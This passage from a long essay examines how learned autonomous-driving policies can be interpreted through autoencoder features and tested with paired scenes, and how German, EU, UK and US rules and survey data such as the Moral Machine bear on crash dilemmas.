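This shows that the features are orderly, but it is a weak forecast because the network had received the route instruction as an input. The accuracy was 99.8 per cent for straight routes, 92.9 per cent for left turns and 86.4 per cent for right turns. These figures imply that between 78 and 89 per cent of the scenes had straight routes, so always guessing "straight" would be right that often.

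### Steering the features

Changing a feature gives better evidence of what it does than only observing it does. Gagvani and colleagues raised one feature at a time in three steps, held the others fixed, and had the network choose a trajectory again. Many features had regular effects. Raising the feature with the strongest effect on braking increased braking in all 64 scenes tested, and larger increases generally produced harder braking. Raising another feature moved the end of the path sideways in a consistent direction in 95 per cent of the scenes tested.

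For each feature, the researchers compared how it varied with braking in ordinary scenes with how braking changed when they raised the feature. The two had the same direction for only 57 per cent of features, and for path curvature the figure was 40 per cent. An engineer who notices that a feature rises whenever the car brakes therefore cannot assume that the feature causes the braking.

The team also measured how much the features depend on the camera image. They combined 9,000 images with each of the three route instructions and two past motions, standing still and driving steadily at about 21 km/h. The image alone explained 14.3 per cent of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other two inputs explained another 18.5 per cent. Route and past motion accounted for the remaining two thirds. These shares depend on the chosen inputs, and the two past motions differ greatly.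 In the street emergency, the route and past motion are the same whether or not a motorcyclist is coming, so only the part of the features that depends on the image can differ between the two cases.

Gagvani and colleagues tested that part by editing the images. They turned green lights red in 193 scenes, added a stop sign in 46 and added a pedestrian in 145. They then checked whether the features that rose after an edit also made the car brake when raised by hand. Across the three kinds of edit, the directions agreed in 61 per cent of cases. The correlation was 0.172, a real but weak link that accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation.

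Imperfect editing may have weakened it further. In one example, the software put the pedestrian on the pavement, away from the car's path, where there was no reason to brake. In another, it added an oddly placed stop sign, distorted the scene and deleted parked cars. The experiments were also open-loop, so they did not show how the car would have driven after its first reaction. The pedestrian edits could only show whether a person in the picture makes the car brake, and they did not put a second person in the way of a swerve.

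A dilemma might also involve features that this analysis left out. The clustering dropped 125 of the 384 features because each was active in fewer than 0.5 per cent of the 106,360 scenes, or about 530. Correlations between rare features are unreliable, so dropping them was sensible for finding general patterns, but a feature for a rider approaching in a half-hidden lane would probably have been dropped too. The autoencoder may not have learned such a feature at all because, like a cloned policy, it learns by reducing an average error, which gives very rare situations little weight. The scenes came from Waymo's collection of unusual clips, so even a feature that is common there may be rare on the road.

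### Switching off a faulty feature

Internal features can reveal a driving policy's unsafe tendency before it causes a crash. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (July 2026) studied GTRS, a network that scores each candidate trajectory separately on collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights, progress and other criteria. They placed an autoencoder with 256 features just before the scoring step. To find what a feature influenced, they replaced its value with its average and measured how much each score changed.

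Features that responded to a car ahead affected the collision scores, as they should, especially for trajectories that would have hit that car. But one of them also affected the traffic-light score. Cars often stop close together at red lights, so the network had apparently learned to treat a nearby car as a sign of a traffic light. This error would usually be harmless, but an observer who knew about it could predict mistakes where cars stop for other reasons.

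Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features that strongly influenced several scores. The table shows the effect on the NAVSIM benchmark, where 1 is the best possible result.

| Measure | All features on | Three switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable surface | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the correct direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
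| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Inserting the autoencoder alone had lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, because it reproduces the network's internal values imperfectly. The corrected network still scored higher than the original, without any retraining. However, the car made slower progress, so the correction also changed the car's trade-off between safety and time.

The researchers could repair the fault without understanding it. They chose the three features for their influence on the scores, and they accept that some features have no clear meaning. Switching off a feature also affects every scene where it would have been active. A change that makes a car more cautious on average might make it more or less likely to swerve in the street emergency, and an average score would not show which.

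### Trying the methods on a dilemma

These methods already support some forecasts in common situations. AutoVLA's text indicates the direction of its path about nine times in ten. Features can show whether a network is planning a turn or a stop, and altering those features shows roughly how its path will respond. However, none of the experiments tested a choice between two people.

Testers could do this with the flip-point series for the street emergency, where the car switches from braking to swerving at about 69 m of visible lane in the invented results. A model that writes reasons should mention the hidden lane when less than that is visible and the clear lane when more is. If its text changed at 40 m and its path at 69 m, forecasts based on the text would be wrong for every length in between. Testers could also erase the van, or edit the text to state that the lane is clear, and see whether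 the car's choice changes.

In a network like GTRS, the autoencoder describes each candidate trajectory separately, so an observer could compare the features behind the braking trajectory with those behind the swerve. The observer might find that the swerve loses points for leaving the lane and that the motorcyclist makes no difference, and would then know that the car will also brake when the oncoming lane is empty.

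The autoencoder would need enough emergencies to learn from, and most would have to come from a simulator. Some of its features might represent how simulated images look instead of the danger. Testers would also have to repeat the work after retraining, since the retrained network may use different features.

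## Legal duties and responsibility for choices nobody wrote

The law applies to all of a learned policy's choices, including those that testers cannot forecast. The most detailed legal rules on dilemmas are meant for software that engineers program in advance, and it is often unclear how a trained network could comply with them.

### The German rules

Germany's rules began with the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a bishop. Three of its 20 rules deal directly with unavoidable harm:

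- Rule 7 puts human life above other legally protected interests. The car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- Rule 8 concerns real choices between one life and another. The commission thinks these depend too much on the situation for anyone to program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, and people who create traffic risks may not sacrifice those who are not involved.

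Rule 9 adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which seems to contradict the ban on offsetting. The commission explains that such programming happens before anyone knows who the victims will be. If it lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest, much as vaccination is, although it will harm a few people. The commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree on cases where everyone is already in danger and the car can only affect how many survive.

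Lowering everyone's risk equally is hard. Suppose a city has 100 street emergencies a year, each with a 10 per cent chance that a motorcyclist is in the half-hidden lane. Under the hand-written planner's harm scores, braking every time causes a total harm of 10, all to pedestrians, while swerving every time causes an expected harm of 8, all to motorcyclists. Swerving does less harm overall, but it raises the risk for someone who rides a motorcycle every day and seldom walks, so it fails the commission's condition.

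Germany's autonomous driving act of 2021 made some of these rules law. It began as the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), a bill from the federal government. Under the bill, every driverless car needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
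2. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account, and human life has the highest priority.
3. If it cannot avoid endangering human life either way, it must provide for no further weighting by personal characteristics.

The second and third requirements were still in force in May 2026, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). By then, parliament had approved an amendment that allows cars with an EU approval to operate without a separate German one but leaves the rules on dilemmas unchanged (Deutscher Bundestag, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026).

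The act omits two parts of rule 9, the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of people who are not involved. The law firm CMS notes in *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* that the act does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments, such as counting the people each manoeuvre would endanger. The constitution may still limit such counting. In a 2006 case about aviation security, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The commission follows that judgment but notes that lawyers and philosophers dispute it.

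In the street emergency, the act seems to allow the car either to brake or to swerve. Both manoeuvres endanger a person, so the priority of life over property does not decide between them, and the car can choose either without considering who the people are. Rule 9 could favour braking if the motorcyclist counts as uninvolved, but the act does not include that part of the rule.

### Breaking a traffic rule with permission

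The act is much more specific about norm conflicts. If a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself in a minimal-risk condition, usually by stopping somewhere safe. The car then proposes a manoeuvre to a technical supervisor, a person outside the car who can approve it. The Bundesregierung gives the example of an obstacle blocking a lane beside a solid centre line, which is much like the case of the unloading van.

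This procedure assigns the choice to a person who has time to consider it. The car must still check each manoeuvre the supervisor orders and reject any that would endanger someone.

The supervisor can't intervene in time when a pedestrian is 12 m ahead. In its explanation, the government excludes sudden disturbances from the procedure and expects the car to handle them itself. German law therefore leaves fast, dangerous conflicts to the software and provides human judgment only for slow, common ones.

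### Other jurisdictions

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets technical requirements for approving driverless systems. Like the German act, it prohibits weighting people by their personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also prohibits putting the safety of people inside the car above that of people outside. In Fiona Woollard's example, a car carrying a mother and child can miss three pedestrians only by hitting a wall. A built-in preference for the passengers would break this second rule, but the rule does not require the car to hit the wall.

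The regulation covers driverless vehicles that operate within a set area, along a fixed route or in car parks. In May 2026, manufacturers could still get EU approval only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a regulation for automated driving systems. The draft relies on audits of how manufacturers manage safety, on tests and on monitoring after release. It also requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. This approach could accommodate learned policies more easily than a list of required functions, because the manufacturer has to justify the behaviour of the whole system, however it was built.

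Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. The act itself has no rule for choosing between victims, and the general standard of "careful and competent" driving gives little guidance about an emergency in which even a careful driver would hit someone. A car could meet that standard on average and still treat children and adults differently in the rare cases where it must choose.

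The United States has no federal rule on how a car should choose between people. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, and states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. After a crash, courts can consider whether the product was defective or the company negligent. A company might therefore not learn that a choice was unacceptable until its cars had made it.

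### A ban written for programmers

The ban on weighting by personal characteristics is the clearest of these rules. A hand-written planner can comply by leaving age and gender out of its cost function, as Geisslinger and colleagues did, and an inspector can check this by reading the formula. However, another variable can stand in for a personal characteristic. For example, if a planner estimated each pedestrian's mass from their height, its harm formula would give a slightly higher score to a 30 kg child than to a 75 kg adult hit at the same speed.

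A learned policy receives pixels, which show a person's height, build, posture and clothing. Training can make its choice depend on any of these, even if nobody at the company intended or noticed it. For example, the recorded drivers may have steered more sharply around children, or the training data may have contained few people in wheelchairs. The policy has no list of variables that someone could inspect to find such a dependence.

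In explaining the rule, the German government refers to driving processes that engineers program in advance and describes the law as a framework for "Programmierungsparameter" (programming parameters). This explanation fits only systems programmed this way, because none of the billions of parameters in a trained network is a setting for age.

Under the act, the system must not "provide for" (*vorsehen*) a weighting by personal characteristics, and this wording can be read in two ways. It could mean that nobody may design such a weighting, in which case a learned policy complies as long as its developers did not put one in. It could also mean that the finished system may not behave as if it had one, whatever its developers intended.

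The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better. The government bases the rule on the constitutional guarantee of human dignity and the right to life, and a person endangered because of their age has the same complaint whether the preference came from a programmer or from training. In *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) raises the related concern that permitting algorithms to decide over life and death could be understood as approving of the unequal worth of human lives. The public could understand it that way even if nobody had written the preference.

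Rule 18 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving also supports this reading. It permits systems that learn while driving only if they do not undermine the other rules. Most policies in use today finish learning before release, so rule 18 does not literally cover them, but it would be odd to apply the ban only to cars that learn on the road.

A network that could not tell children from adults would satisfy the ban but drive badly. German traffic regulations require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children, older people and people who need help. The car must therefore respond to age as it approaches the parked van, but ignore age if it later has to choose between two people. Engineers can put these duties in separate parts of a hand-written planner. A learned policy may use the same internal features for both, so removing the features that represent age could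 make the car less careful around children.

### Evidence from paired scenes

Under the German federal government's bill, the manufacturer gives the licensing authority a binding declaration that its car meets the requirements. During a transitional period, this declaration is enough for any requirement the authority cannot yet test. For the ban on using personal characteristics, the declaration is weak evidence of compliance unless the manufacturer has run suitable tests.

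A suitable test would present the policy with pairs of scenes that differ only in whether a child or an adult steps out 12 m ahead of the car. The person's position and speed, the light, the van and the visible length of the oncoming lane would be the same in both scenes. Testers would record whether the car brakes or swerves in each.

Only the pairs in which the choice differs provide evidence of a preference. Let b be the number of pairs in which the car swerves for the child but not for the adult, and c the number in which it does the reverse. If age makes no difference, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, measures the imbalance with

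(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose the car makes the same choice in 940 of 1,000 pairs, swerves only for the child in 42 and swerves only for the adult in 18. The test statistic is (42 − 18)² / 60 = 9.6. If age made no difference, an imbalance this large would occur by chance in well under 1 per cent of such tests. The car swerves for children 2.4 percentage points more often, which puts motorcyclists at greater risk when the pedestrian is a child. The law forbids this kind of preference, although many people would approve of it.

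Testers should concentrate on scenes near the point where the car's choice flips. Suppose this flip point is 69 m for adults, as in the earlier invented results, and 64 m for children. If the curve is about as steep as in those results, the swerve rates would be as follows.

| Visible lane | Adult steps out | Child steps out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5 points |
| 66 m | 43% | 55% | 12 points |

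A company that ran all its pairs at 20 m would find almost no difference and could honestly report that its car treats children and adults alike.

The pairs also need controls. Any change to an image can alter a network's choice, so testers should run other pairs that differ only in the colour of a jacket. They should use many different figures of children and adults, because the network may respond to a peculiarity of a single figure. A separate comparison using a short adult would help to distinguish the effect of size from that of age, since a child is narrower than an adult and the car needs less room to pass. Editing photographs can also introduce errors, as the Purdue experiments showed.

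Recording only the car's choice of manoeuvre would miss another kind of unequal treatment. A car that always brakes in its lane may still respond later to a child than to an adult. A delay of 0.1 seconds would raise the impact speed from 24 to about 30 km/h. The car has not weighed one person against another, so it may comply with the ban even on the stricter reading. But the child is hit harder because of a personal characteristic. Testers should compare reaction times and impact speeds as well as manoeuvres.

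No number of test pairs can prove that a policy has no preference, and 1,000 pairs without a difference would show only that differences are rare. The German and EU rules prohibit any weighting and set no tolerance. A regulator that wants to approve learned policies will have to set a tolerance, or each company will in effect choose its own.

Developers could also train a policy to pass. They could add a penalty to the training objective whenever the policy responds differently to the two scenes in a pair:

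total loss = driving loss + λ × D( π(child scene), π(adult scene) )

D measures how far the probabilities of braking and swerving differ between the scenes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers would have to apply the penalty only to scenes in which every manoeuvre endangers someone, because elsewhere it would teach the car not to take the extra care that children need. They would also need to test the result on new pairs, since a network can learn to respond equally to both scenes in each training pair and still treat people differently in other scenes.

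Road records cannot replace these tests. The bill requires the car's keeper to store data about crashes, near-crashes and unplanned swerves, including position, speed, acceleration and software version. The list does not include camera images, so the data could show that the car swerved but might not show whether it had detected a child. The commission recommended that a neutral body keep a central catalogue of scenarios, possibly with acceptance tests. Paired scenes would fit well in such a catalogue, particularly if companies could not see them before the test.

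### Whether a learned choice has an author

When an engineer writes a rule that makes the car brake for the pedestrian, someone has decided in advance who will bear the risk, but nobody in particular makes that choice when a network learns to brake from millions of recordings. Some people conclude that the developer is less responsible for the learned choice. They argue that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and that the developer could do neither.

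Roff accepts part of this reasoning. A learning system acts in a changing world, away from its builders, so she concludes, citing the philosopher Andreas Matthias, that they have "at best, mediated and distanced (if any) responsibility" for its behaviour. But she also thinks it is absurd to say the car has a moral duty not to kill, and sensible to question the engineers who chose its objectives. These views are compatible if the engineers are only distantly responsible for a particular swerve but directly responsible for the reward that favoured swerving.

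The commission is concerned that a programmer who settles such dilemmas in advance makes a life-or-death decision on behalf of someone else. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with commission member Christoph Lütge, has the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". The commission extends this concern to self-learning machines, even though no programmer seems to make their choices, because the person in the car has not made the decision in either case.

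The extent of the developer's control also counts against the argument from missing authorship. Developers select the recordings, set the size of the collision penalty and choose the fallback, and each of these decisions can determine whether the car brakes or swerves. They have months to think about them. They may not know how each decision will affect the car's response in the street emergency, but they know it will have some effect, and they can run tests to find out what it is.

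Imagine three companies whose cars all swerve more readily for children, although nobody wrote that preference:

- The first company never ran paired tests.
- The second found the preference and released the car anyway.
- The third found it, retrained the network and confirmed on new scenes that it had gone. A crash later revealed that it remained on wet roads at night.

The second company is much more to blame than the third, and the first is negligent if paired tests were practical. Authorship is the same in all three cases, so the difference in blame comes from what each company knew, what it could have found out and what it did before release.

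Written rules can also produce choices that nobody consciously made. If an engineer sets a penalty for leaving the lane with only ordinary traffic in mind, nobody has decided that the car should hit a pedestrian to stay in its lane. We would still expect the company to have tested what its formula does in an emergency, and there seems to be little reason to expect less of a company that trained a network.

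The commission's comparison with airbags suggests a reasonable standard. A death caused by an airbag that inflates improperly is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to minimise the risk. Engineers are expected to test airbags even though they do not choose which passenger a faulty one will injure. For learned policies, the same standard would require manufacturers to select data carefully, use a defensible reward and search seriously for bad choices before release.

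Whether a company chose its cars' behaviour makes some moral difference. A company that deliberately programs its cars to endanger motorcyclists for the sake of children has adopted a policy about whose safety counts for more, and most people would judge it more harshly than a company that tried to prevent this preference but missed it. But that excuse weakens as the emergencies recur. If they occurred once in 10 million miles, a fleet driving a billion miles a year would meet about 100 of them a year, and after the first few the company could no longer call its cars' behaviour unforeseeable. The commission's rule 11 requires manufacturers and operators to observe systems they have already delivered and improve them where possible.

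If a company finds a bad preference and cannot remove it by retraining, it can still control where and whether the car drives. The German government takes this approach to traffic rules that a car cannot follow. For example, it suggests that a route with ungated level crossings may be unsuitable for a car that cannot handle them. A company could likewise keep its cars off streets where parked vans often hide the oncoming lane, or limit their speed there.

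Large companies also divide the work among many people. One team selects the recordings, another designs the reward, and managers approve the release, so each can truthfully deny having chosen what the car did. The law can assign duties to the company instead of trying to identify an individual who made the choice. Germany does this through the manufacturer's binding declaration. Britain's act requires a company to take responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and makes it an offence to withhold or falsify important safety information. A company that discovered an age preference and concealed it could therefore commit an offence even though nobody had written the preference.

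According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the keeper of a car in Germany is liable for injuries it causes in operation, even if the keeper is not at fault, and a failure of the automation generally does not excuse the keeper. The technical supervisor is liable only for negligence in that role. Victims can claim directly from the insurer. An injured motorcyclist should therefore be paid whether the car's choice came from a rule or a network, and the insurer and manufacturer can argue afterwards about who bears the cost.

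Roff's proposal to question the engineers' objectives is a good start, but it covers only part of what they decide. Two developers can use the same reward and still get policies that choose differently if one keeps its policy closer to how it originally drove. An investigator who asked only about objectives would miss this difference. A useful investigation would also examine which recordings the developers used, what they tested, what they found and who approved the release.

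### Survey majorities as a specification

If developers are responsible for choices in dilemmas, they may want to base those choices on public opinion. The best-known attempt to measure that opinion is the Moral Machine, an online experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants saw two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash and chose who should die. The characters included children, pensioners, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. By 2018, the experiment had collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

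In the same year, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues showed how a machine could use these answers. They fitted a formula to the choices of each of 1.3 million participants and combined the formulas into one that a machine could apply to new dilemmas. Such a formula is precise enough that anyone could calculate what it prescribes for a given crash, which they couldn't do from a set of driving demonstrations. It would also give the public some influence over a decision that companies now make privately.

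Roff objects that surveys measure what people think, which may differ from what morality requires. She also cites classic experiments in which people's preferences about risky choices are inconsistent. These objections limit what a survey can show, but a defender could reply that philosophers have not agreed on the right answer either, and that a democratic choice is better than one made by a company. Legislatures have to vote on many moral questions despite the same difficulty.

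The more serious objection is that a car following the Moral Machine's preference for the young would break the German and EU rules. Constitutional rights exist to protect people against majorities, so a majority's wish to save children does not remove an older person's claim to equal protection. Developers could remove age, gender and occupation from the formula and keep only the number of people. That would comply with the explicit text of the German act but could still conflict with the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another.

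Majorities can also fail to give a consistent answer. This can happen when the car can brake, swerve into the oncoming lane or mount the pavement, and three equally large groups rank these options differently.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brake | Oncoming lane | Pavement |
| B | Oncoming lane | Pavement | Brake |
| C | Pavement | Brake | Oncoming lane |

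Two thirds of respondents prefer braking over entering the oncoming lane, two thirds prefer the oncoming lane over the pavement, and two thirds prefer the pavement over braking. Whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers another. Combining formulas that score the options for each person avoids this loop, but the result then depends on how strongly the method assumes each person feels, and a choice between two pictures gives little information about that.

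The survey's results also depend on who answered. The participants were volunteers with internet access, not a representative sample of any country. Preferences varied between regions, and the preference for saving the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. A carmaker would have to choose between one formula for the whole world and a different one for each market, and the results don't determine which it should choose.

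The questions also leave out the uncertainty a real car faces. A survey could ask more useful questions, such as how likely a hidden motorcyclist must be before the car should brake, and whether a careless pedestrian should bear more of the risk. German law answers neither question. The survey answers could inform a regulator without binding it, but someone with the authority would still have to adopt a rule, publish it and answer for its results.
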